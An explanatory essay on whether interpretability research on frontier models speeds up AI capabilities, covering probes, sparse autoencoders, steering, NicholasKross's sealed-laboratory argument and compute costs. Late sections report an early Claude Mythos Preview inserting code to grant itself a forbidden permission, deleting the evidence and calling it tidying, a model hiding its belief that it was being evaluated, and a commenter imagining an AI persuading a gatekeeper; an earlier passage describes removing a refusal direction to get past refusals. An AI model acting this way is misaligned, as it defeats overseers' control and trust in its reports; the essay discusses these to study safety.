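# Dual-use risk in interpretability research on frontier models

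## What does interpretability research do, and why might it be dual-use?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Much of it aims to make AI safer, on the reasoning that a developer who can see how a model reaches its answers is more likely to notice when something has gone wrong. The same knowledge might also help developers build stronger models, so the field may be "dual-use", a term first applied to technologies with both peaceful and harmful applications. The question matters most for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability yet reached.

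### Weights and activations

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. Training compares the model's prediction for a stretch of text with the token that actually follows, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Researchers measure the amount of computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long review of the field, reports that in almost all cases developers do not understand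 the mechanisms behind the capabilities their models acquire.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, are different for every input. One of the models that *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines has 32 layers (successive stages of the calculation), and at each layer it holds 4,096 numbers for every token. These numbers can be pictured as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space describes how to move the point by raising some numbers and lowering others. Much of interpretability rests on the observation that many concepts seem to correspond to directions.

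### What an analyst can do with them

Take the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." It is false, and a capable model has presumably absorbed enough geography for that to show up somewhere in its activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went looking for the place in Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They ran a large set of simple true and false statements through the models and recorded the activations at the full stop of each sentence. Then they averaged the activations of the true statements (μ⁺), averaged those of the false statements (μ⁻), and subtracted:

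θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result, θ, is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. To classify a new sentence, researchers subtract the overall average from its activations, multiply each coordinate by the matching coordinate of θ, and add up the products. A positive total suggests the sentence is true, and a negative total suggests it is false. In a toy model with only two numbers per activation, true statements might average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). If the Chicago sentence lands at (1.2, 4), subtracting the average leaves (−0.8, 3), and the total is −1.6, which suggests the sentence is false. The second number is far from its average, but it tracks something other than truth, so its weight in θ is zero.

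One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept or state from a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and their results suggest that these probes detect more than familiar-sounding text. A likely continuation can make a negated sentence false. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the largest Llama 2 model rates France as the most probable country. Probes trained on likelihood alone did worse than chance on some datasets of negated sentences. But probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly judged over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words in the two larger models, which is hard to explain unless the direction they read in the activations captures something fairly general.

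"The truth direction" is a fair description for simple facts at a well-chosen layer, but a simplification elsewhere. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain sentences about cities and found that it classified negated sentences almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10, and correctly only from the middle layers on. A usable direction for arithmetic, and for statements that required real counting, appeared much later in the model. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) also reports a second direction, at right angles to the first, that separated true from false answers better than chance.

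A probe can only find what its maker thought to look for, because someone has to label the examples, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original activations from those features. Researchers use this design because of a hypothesis called superposition, which holds that models can represent many more concepts than they have dimensions because only a few concepts are active at once. For the Chicago sentence, an analyst would hope for a short list of features, perhaps one for American cities, one for Canada and one for incorrect claims, though the dictionary might not contain the last of these. Sharkey and colleagues cite autoencoders that had no good feature for refusing harmful requests because their builders had trained them on general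 text and no chats. The rewriting also loses information. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Neither tool explains how the model gets from "Chicago" to "false". To explain that, an analyst traces a circuit, the set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Marks and Tegmark took a first step of this kind. They ran the model on a true sentence about Toronto and stored its activations. Then they ran the Chicago sentence many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and measured how far the answer shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. In the model with 13 billion parameters, the swaps that mattered fell into three groups: over the name of the city, over the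 end of the sentence, and at the point where the answer forms. A full circuit analysis would also explain what each component contributes and test the explanation by experiment. Researchers have mostly done this for tasks they chose for their simplicity, which Sharkey and colleagues warn makes circuit analysis look easier than it is.

The last technique, steering, changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. If θ is the direction that the model uses, then adding it to the activations of a false statement should make the model treat the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. Their direction scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and subtracting it from true statements to make the model treat them as false scored 0.97. A direction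 from logistic regression, the standard way to build a probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified statements about equally well. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies the same test to plain questions. Removing the truth direction while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" should change its answer from "Yes" to "No".

A direction that reveals a concept inside a model may give little or no control over it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but deleting the probe's direction restored the right answer in none of 25 cases. Deleting the direction for the particular wrong word restored it in 11. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests why only some directions give control. Pushing a small model along the refusal direction could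 make it open with a refusal, because it can always produce one. Pushing it towards correctness gave no comparable control, because a correct answer requires the specific fact. If this holds more widely, steering alone can add only so much to a model's abilities, because it may bring out knowledge the model already has but does not supply new knowledge.

### Three kinds of interpretability work

All of these techniques start from a finished model. The forum post *Transparency Trichotomy*, using a scheme from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, calls this transparency via inspection and distinguishes it from transparency via training and transparency via architecture.

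Inspecting a trained model takes people, or software that can stand in for them, but no large training run. For example, researchers went through the 64 features in the first layer of InceptionV1, an image model, and judged that 28 were Gabor filters, which respond to stripes at a particular angle. Work of this kind on models that someone else has trained is called analysis-only research. In a typical case, *The Geometry of Truth*, two academics at Northeastern University and MIT examined Llama 2 models, which Meta had paid to train. They could do this because the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and examine their learned parameters. Ordinary users of a closed model see only its output, so outside analysts depend on privileged access, which is permission to examine the model more deeply.

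Transparency via training changes the training objective to reward readability as well as accurate prediction. The developer might push most of the weights to zero, or force the activations into a limited code. The weak point is the measure of readability, because training will find whatever scores well on it. *Transparency Trichotomy* predicts that any measure simple enough to use in training will yield only a weak understanding of the model. Results up to early 2025 were also discouraging. Many of the attempts that Sharkey and colleagues review reduced performance, and overlapping concepts became tangled together again.

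Transparency via architecture means designing a model with a readable structure. The classic example is a decision tree. Concept bottleneck models are closer to today's systems, and they have to pass their reasoning through a layer of concepts that humans chose in advance. One slot in that layer could stand for "this statement is false", so researchers wouldn't have to search for the direction that represents falsehood afterwards. But a readable design can still grow too large to follow, as a decision tree would with five million variables instead of five.

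Both of these approaches require training a model, and the model has to be large for the results to be relevant to frontier models. Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model, can avoid some of the cost of starting from scratch. Even so, a group that uses either approach is building models as well as studying them.

### What the risk is

The best-known official definition of dual-use research comes from biology. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page from ASPR, the US government's office for health emergencies, gives the definition from a 2012 federal policy, which covers life-sciences research that can be reasonably expected to provide knowledge or products that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat". *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the White House replaced the earlier oversight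 frameworks in July 2026, but the definition still provides a useful contrast with interpretability. The fear about a dangerous virus is that somebody will use a published method to do harm. Interpretability research can be dual-use without anyone misapplying it. A company reads a paper on how models store facts, uses it to train a better model, and sells the result, as it would with any other useful finding.

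A better name for this is a capabilities externality, which is a gain in AI capabilities that arises as a side effect of safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire in this way, and argue that researchers should aim to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) calls the advance of safety relative to overall capabilities "differential safety progress". The risk here is that general capabilities advance faster without matching progress in safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this matters because stronger systems at the very least amplify existing dangers such as weaponization and large-scale disinformation, and might one day be more powerful than the people who are supposed to control them.

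Helping one user misuse one model is a different risk from advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues describe work that found a "refusal direction" in chat models, much as Marks and Tegmark found a direction for truth. Somebody with an open-weight model can remove the refusal direction and get answers to requests the model would otherwise refuse. That may well be dangerous, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge or advance the frontier.

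How much a piece of research advances the frontier depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a company would have found the same technique a month later, the research made the technique available one month sooner. The research's impact also depends on knowledge spillover, the spread of one group's findings to others who can use them for their own ends. Researchers can try to limit spillover through differential publishing, which means deciding how widely to share each result based on its likely benefit and harm.

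### The worry and the hope

The basic worry is that people can more easily improve a system they understand. Sharkey and colleagues, who generally support the field, list several ways this could happen. Knowing which steps of a calculation don't affect the answer would let developers skip them and run models faster. Knowing how a model processes particular examples could guide the choice of training data. Analysts might find and repair faults in a model's reasoning, or design new components around structures they already understand, for which the review cites attempts from 2022 and 2023.

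Researchers hope that a model is also easier to make safe if people understand how it works. A probe could monitor a model in use and flag signs of deception. Auditors could look for dangerous behaviour that no test question provokes. With far better tools than today's, they might even show that a model contains no mechanism for a certain kind of harm.

The same interpretability finding can often improve both safety and capabilities. A direction in a model's activations that marks false statements could serve as part of a lie detector, but it could also help a company build a more accurate and more profitable assistant. Sharkey and colleagues reported in January 2025 that interpretability had so far contributed little to either goal. The field had produced few tools that made leading systems safer in the real world, and developers still generally trained their models with techniques that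 did not rely on understanding them.

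## Why would it matter who trained the model?

A laboratory that worries about making AI more capable could study only models that others have trained. The forum writer NicholasKross argues in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* (May 2023) that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### The sealed laboratory

NicholasKross imagines a laboratory that does only interpretability research. Its researchers can read whatever the rest of the field publishes, but they can't share anything they learn outside the lab. NicholasKross asks whether someone who works there speeds up the development of more capable AI.

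The answer depends on which models the laboratory can use. If it can only study existing ones, such as ChatGPT, it needs much less computing power than a developer, and it probably won't advance capabilities by "just scaling it up". It still produces knowledge that could help developers. If the laboratory can train models comparable in size to the best available, NicholasKross thinks it is likely to advance capabilities. The case against the analysis-only laboratory is the less obvious of the two, and it has four steps:

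1. A laboratory that cannot train its own models has too little computing power to advance capabilities through scale.
2. Its analysis nevertheless creates knowledge that helps people build more capable models.
3. People will use that knowledge, either inside the laboratory or at trusted partners.
4. So an analysis-only laboratory risks advancing capabilities, as a laboratory that trains large models does.

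NicholasKross then considers how widely the laboratory shares its results. If it never releases anything, no developer can use its work to make a model safer, and its donors have wasted their money. If it shares results with a few leading developers, NicholasKross expects even well-meaning ones to build stronger models without getting better at steering them. Publishing the results would extend the same problem to every other developer. Choosing a different model to study doesn't help much either. Small models may be too simple to reveal anything about dangerous systems, while work on the newest models speeds up progress at the frontier.

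### What a shortage of computing power prevents

The first premise is true, but it covers only one kind of progress. A laboratory can raise capabilities in at least three ways. It can scale up, by training a larger model or using more data; it can discover something general about how models work or learn, which any developer could use in building the next one; or it can improve the model it already has, for instance by repairing a fault in its reasoning. A shortage of computing power prevents scaling but not the other two. Scaling also depends least on interpretability, since a developer can build a bigger model without understanding the last one.

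*The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* describes a case in which a general insight into how language models work led DeepMind to train a model that outperformed its competitors. OpenAI or Microsoft could have applied the same insight to their own models.

How much an insight helps the people who find it depends partly on their computing power. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. They compared Transformers, the design behind modern language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.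 So the Transformer gave a larger advantage to those with enough computing power to train further.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a deliberately extreme model of this effect. Let T be the computing power available for training, A the quality of the algorithms and C the resulting capabilities. The usual assumption is that C = A × T, so that better algorithms help everyone in proportion. In the extreme model they help only while T is larger than A, which amounts to:

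C = T × min(A, T)

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose a small laboratory with T = 10 improves its algorithms from A = 5 to A = 100. Its capabilities double from 50 to 100 and then stop rising. If it passes the algorithms to a partner with T = 1,000, the partner's capabilities rise twentyfold, from 5,000 to 100,000.

These numbers are limited evidence. The models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the algorithms were network designs and training methods, which may behave differently from interpretability findings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also notes that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were scaling up. Still, the results suggest that a shortage of computing power limits what a laboratory can do with its own discoveries but gives little protection once a partner with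 more computing power has them.

Improving an existing model takes less computing power, but the gains are probably limited. One commenter on NicholasKross's essay gives the example of a model trained to predict human chess moves. By removing the neurons associated with bad moves, an analyst might get it to play as well as the top tenth of the players it learned from. The commenter doubts that this could ever make it as good as Stockfish, a leading chess program. This is an untested guess, but it fits the earlier evidence that steering brings out abilities a model already has.

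### Does knowledge do harm if it stays inside?

Analysis creates knowledge, but it is much less obvious that the knowledge helps anyone build a stronger model, and researchers who do this work sometimes deny that it does. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for tracing how the parts of a model communicate, and states that the method does not "improve generative capabilities". That is believable of the method itself. But the second premise is about what people learn by using the method, which could include a fact about language models that a developer would like to know.

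In 2023, the forum post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but that if it became successful enough to matter for safety, it would come across serious capability improvements first. If that guess is right, the second premise becomes true at about the time interpretability becomes useful. A commenter on the post adds that developers, who have mostly improved their models by tinkering, may look to interpretability for ideas as each attempt gets more expensive.

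The third premise conflicts with the thought experiment, because a sealed laboratory cannot share its findings with trusted partners. It could use them internally, but an analysis-only laboratory has no frontier model to improve. It might make a better version of an open-weight model that nobody outside would ever use. So if the seal is perfect, the laboratory doesn't advance the frontier at all. Real seals are imperfect, though. Staff change jobs, and a new director can reverse a policy of secrecy, so findings that are harmless while they stay inside may be released later.

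Secrecy limits the risk much less at a laboratory that trains frontier models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, December 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. That may keep a discovery from competitors, but Anthropic can still use it in its own next model.

The essay also omits a compromise in which a laboratory releases its verdicts but keeps its methods secret. For example, it might tell a developer that a model appears to conceal its actions, but not explain how it found out. The developer could then delay the release, and would learn little that helps to build a stronger model. However, a company may not hold back an expensive product because of a warning it cannot check.

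The remaining conclusion, that both laboratories carry some risk, is true but weak. A funder can't tell from it whether the analysis-only laboratory carries half the risk of the other or a thousandth of it.

### Seeing without steering

NicholasKross also gives rules of thumb for judging a project. A project is dangerous if it gives "a higher-resolution picture of an AI's thought patterns" without a reliable way to change them. It is less dangerous if it helps people steer the model, or if it makes a model they rely on safer but less powerful or less general.

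The essay argues that a clearer picture of a model can be dangerous because understanding without control can still help a developer get more out of the model, while doing little for safety. Someone in a self-driving car that is about to hit a wall gains nothing from a better estimate of the angle of impact. A partial picture may make things worse, because developers might correct the problems they can see and then trust a model whose deeper faults remain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. A commenter on the essay worries that an AI that wanted access to the internet might find it easier to persuade a human gatekeeper if the gatekeeper could check its statements with interpretability tools.

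Unlike the car in the analogy, which is already moving, an unreleased model can still be held back by its developer. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah makes this point in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, where he calls interpretability a "mulligan", golf's term for a second try at a shot. If developers inspect the finished model and find that it has learned something dangerous, they can throw it away and train another without knowing how to repair it. Olah's argument assumes that the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

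Developers now have tools that help with this kind of inspection. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. A good reconstruction means the description preserved much of the information in the activations. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. This matters because a model that detects a test might behave differently outside it.

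The news site Transformer reports in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inserted code to give itself a permission it was not supposed to have, then removed the evidence and described the removal as innocent tidying. A tool that puts activations into words gave the removal the label "cleanup to avoid detection". This gave researchers a reason to distrust the model's explanation, though it gave no one a new way to control the model. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a clearer view of a model's internals could also help find out what dangerous knowledge it holds.

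The rule seems defensible only if a developer would release the model whatever the inspection showed. The essay may also understate the risks of steering. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argues that the ability to steer a powerful AI system is itself a powerful capability. Companies would presumably pay for a model that did exactly what they wanted. Another commenter, on NicholasKross's essay, points out that people could steer a model towards an ideology and use it to mass-produce fake news.

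### Rules of thumb and the record

One commenter found a deeper problem with the rules in NicholasKross's essay. The essay defines interpretability work as dangerous when it raises a system's capabilities without making the system more aligned with human goals, so applying the definition means comparing the two effects. But one rule treats any project that makes powerful models easier to train as dangerous, however much it does for safety. A method that makes training 1% cheaper and also reliably catches models that lie would be dangerous under the rule but not under the definition. The commenter asked whether the essay was proposing a trade-off or a set of principles.

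NicholasKross replied that both uses of "dangerous" fit the basic idea that most interpretability work makes it more efficient to train or use increasingly powerful models. This doesn't answer the objection, because even if most interpretability work has that effect, the reply covers only the capability gain and not the safety gain. The rules might still be useful as warnings that a project needs a closer look, but they aren't enough to decide whether it is worth doing.

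NicholasKross acknowledges that there was little evidence of harm at the time. The essay predicts that if interpretability were safe, developers would quickly adopt new methods to make their largest models safer, even if this made the models somewhat less capable. Some developers did use interpretability techniques in training. But the essay cites no case in which information from an interpretability tool had changed the development of a mainstream model, and concludes that people often ignored the work or found it not very useful. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* similarly argued in August 2023 that most mechanistic interpretability was not even aimed at being useful yet. Findings that nobody uses cannot speed anything up, which is a problem for the third premise.

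In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss more. These safety applications make interpretability more valuable than it looked in 2023. They also mean that nobody can still dismiss the risk by arguing that developers ignore the research.

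### Five arrangements

The two branches of the thought experiment leave out most of the ways people do this research. Some researchers train tiny models to study, and others retrain a model somebody else built. The table shows which routes to capability gain are open to them under each of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Scale | General insight | Improvement of the model at hand |
|---|---|---|---|
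| Small models trained for study | Closed | Open, if the finding also holds for large models | Open, but the model is too weak for it to matter |
| Open-weight models | Closed | Open | Open, because researchers can alter the model |
| Privileged access to a closed model | Closed to the analysts, open to the developer | Open, and the developer may hear of it first | Mostly through the developer |
| Further training of someone else's model | Open only as far as the training budget allows | Open | Open, and often the purpose of the work |
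| Training one's own frontier model | Open | Open, and the laboratory can use it in its next model | Open |

Researchers in the first row train models that are far from the frontier. In one project NicholasKross describes, researchers trained a small network to add numbers modulo a prime, which works like adding hours on a clock, and then worked out the unusual method it had learned. A better version of that network would have no commercial value. Such work might still produce a general insight, though small models can mislead. A well-known rule from 2020 for dividing computing power between model size and training data turned out to be wrong, and Gundlach and colleagues report that small experiments were part of the reason.

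Open-weight models let outsiders study something much closer to a commercial system. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and claimed that most of its neurons have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator thezvi calls this an important result but thinks the excitement around it was excessive. If the claim holds up, Goodfire gained a general insight without having to train the model, and every developer can read about it.

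Analysts with privileged access may have little computing power of their own, but they work alongside a company that has a great deal. According to Mathur, Amodei has called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees, who would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate. An evaluator who explains a fault well enough for the company to fix it may also have explained how to make a better model.

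Analysis is also hard to separate from training. The written descriptions of activations come from two trained copies of the model under study, so a tool for reading a model can itself require further training. Goodfire's *Intentional design* sets out a plan to use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. This could remove a dangerous habit or teach a skill more efficiently. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this kind of research but takes seriously the worry that frontier developers might use the techniques to make models more capable and, in doing so, break the tools they rely on for audits.

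The risk therefore depends only partly on who trained the model. A student who trains a toy network poses almost no risk, but an evaluator inside a frontier company may train nothing and still give an insight to the people best able to exploit it. The distinction matters most in the last row, where one organisation can make a discovery, keep it secret and use it to train a stronger model.

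## How much computing power does each kind of work need?

Studying a model usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, though the fraction depends on the technique. A probe takes almost none, while building a full set of sparse autoencoders for a large model can be a serious engineering project.

### Training a frontier model

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros) to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 24 times as much. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

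These are outsiders' estimates, and some are much better than others. Epoch AI estimated the figure for GPT-4 from the hardware OpenAI used and the training time. When a company discloses too little for that, it infers the figure from benchmark scores, because models trained with more computing power tend to score higher. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, but labels the number speculative.

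The best public information on computing power for the closed models of 2026 is an upper limit from Anthropic, which gives no figure for any single model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said these included models that had advanced the frontier. This is less computing power than the earlier trend suggested, as Epoch AI had projected that about 30 notable models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

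Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, guessed that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP. The commenter assumed a data centre capable of 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months at 40% utilisation. That calculation shows only how much computing power Anthropic could plausibly have used.

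The final training run also accounts for only part of the computing power a developer uses. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find the best training recipe before starting a long run. Comparing an interpretability project with the final run alone therefore understates how much more computing power the developer uses.

### A worked example

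This example uses an illustrative model with 60 layers, activations 7,000 numbers wide, and 50 billion parameters used for each token. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is somewhat larger. Its activations are 7,168 numbers wide, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, it has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion for each token, because it sends each token through a small selection of its components. The computing power needed to run such a model depends on the number of parameters used for each token, not the total.

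An analyst first has to run text through the model to collect activations. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so 10 billion tokens cost:

2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 10²¹ FLOP

Training a probe takes much less text. Running the model on 10,000 labelled sentences of 20 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens in total, takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Fitting the probe to the resulting activations adds almost no compute.

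A sparse autoencoder with a million features is a large network in its own right. It needs one weight for every pairing of an activation number with a feature to turn activations into features, which makes 7 billion weights, and another 7 billion to turn the features back into activations. Training costs about six operations per parameter per token instead of two, because the procedure must also work out how to adjust each weight. For one layer, the cost is:

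6 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Doing this for all 60 layers takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP. That is a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and a two-thousandth of Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶.

The estimate leaves out storage. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer fill 140 terabytes, and those from all 60 layers fill 8.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The estimate also leaves out failed runs and trial runs to find good settings. And a million features may be too few, since even the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 lost a lot of information. Using 16 million features in each of the 60 layers would raise the estimate to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

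### Real projects

The best-documented project of this kind is a set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models from Google. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports using over 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. At six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A fifth of that is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than the total in the worked example.

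But the Gemma 2 models are far smaller than the model in the example. The project covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, but only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It used so much computing power because the team trained so many autoencoders. They trained them at three places in each layer and made several versions of each, which differed in how many features could be active at once. The main release contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting every version.

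The worked example would need much more computing power if it were equally thorough. Covering three places per layer, with five versions of each, would multiply the total by 15, to about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP. With 16 million features instead of one million, it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁵, more than half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. So analysis takes little computing power at the scale researchers have mostly worked at, but an exhaustive map of a frontier model could take as much as training a strong model did a few years ago.

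Training a single autoencoder takes much less computing power. One with 131,000 features for the 9-billion-parameter model could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. Moving the data was harder. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (slightly more than 20 petabytes), and training one autoencoder at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. They stored the activations because keeping them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model again.

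Google DeepMind's larger successor project, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), announced tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which again has 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. If each tool was trained on 8 billion tokens, as many in the first set were, the training took roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP, excluding failed runs and tuning.

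By then outside companies were working on much larger models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. The company recorded one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. This took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,400 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

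Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the data and used its features to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. The six hours don't include training the autoencoder. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken nearly a week on the same machines, which suggests that engineering skill matters more than computing power here. These figures are all the company's own.

The table compares these costs with the estimate for Grok 4.

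| Work | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations for a probe (example) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 part in 25 billion |
| Training one autoencoder for one layer (example) | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 part in 600,000 |
| Running 10 billion tokens through the model (example) | 10²¹ | 1 part in 500,000 |
| Training one autoencoder for each of 60 layers (example) | 5 × 10²² | 1 part in 10,000 |
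| Gemma Scope, from the figure Lieberum and colleagues report | Over 6 × 10²² | About 1 part in 8,000 |
| Fifteen autoencoders for each of 60 layers (example) | 7.6 × 10²³ | 1 part in 660 |
| Training GPT-4, as Epoch AI estimates | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 part in 24 |

These rows don't include training a large model to be interpretable from the start, which would take about as much computing power as training any other model of that size.

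### What outsiders can study

Analysis that takes little computing power is of little use to researchers who have no strong model to analyse. Epoch AI, cited by the data company Kili Technology, estimated that the best open-weight language models trailed the best closed ones by about four months over the first five months of 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put that model at least four months behind and guessed six, partly because its benchmark scores probably overstate its practical performance. On either estimate, outsiders can study the internals of a model about as capable as the best closed models from earlier the same year.

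Memory is the harder obstacle. An experiment on Kimi K3 may need few operations, but the hardware has to hold the whole model while the experiment runs, including the parameters that any given token doesn't use. 腾讯科技 puts the weights at about 5.56 terabytes in the 16-bit format common in training. The weights alone would fill about 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the calculation itself would need more. A university group might need the GPUs for only an hour, but it would need all of them at once.

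The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared US research facility, keeps large open-weight models loaded on its machines. Researchers write an experiment on an ordinary computer and send it to the facility, which runs it on the model's activations and returns the results. Several groups can use the same loaded copy, so none of them has to pay for the full set of GPUs.

Published tools let outsiders skip the step that needs the most computing power. Lieberum and colleagues released their autoencoders because the cost of training a comprehensive set was limiting research outside industry. Google DeepMind credits the first release with enabling work on hallucination, finding secret information stored in a model, and training safer models.

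### What low cost implies

A group with only enough computing power to train the 60 autoencoders in the worked example can't compete with frontier developers by scaling up. The 5 × 10²² FLOP this takes is about a sixth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. This supports NicholasKross's first premise, about scale.

Scale explains only part of what makes a model capable. A language model's pretraining loss is the error that remains after it has learned to predict text. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and actions. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage. In his comparison of OpenAI's models, as reported by IT之家, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored only 127.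 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. The comparison shows that better methods can matter more than a bigger pretraining run. It doesn't show that small groups could have made these gains, because reinforcement learning also takes computing power.

Interpretability research is also hard to oversee through limits on computing power, because it needs so little. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold for regulating models. Training the 60 autoencoders in the example takes a two-hundredth of that, so a regulator who watched only for large training runs would miss the project.

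Oversight of the developers who might use the findings could also weaken. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal that held that publishing better algorithms would be safe as long as someone monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If companies can build frontier models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, more clusters need monitoring. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may already be, but acknowledges possibly misreading Anthropic's statement. The same concern applies to interpretability findings that improve training.

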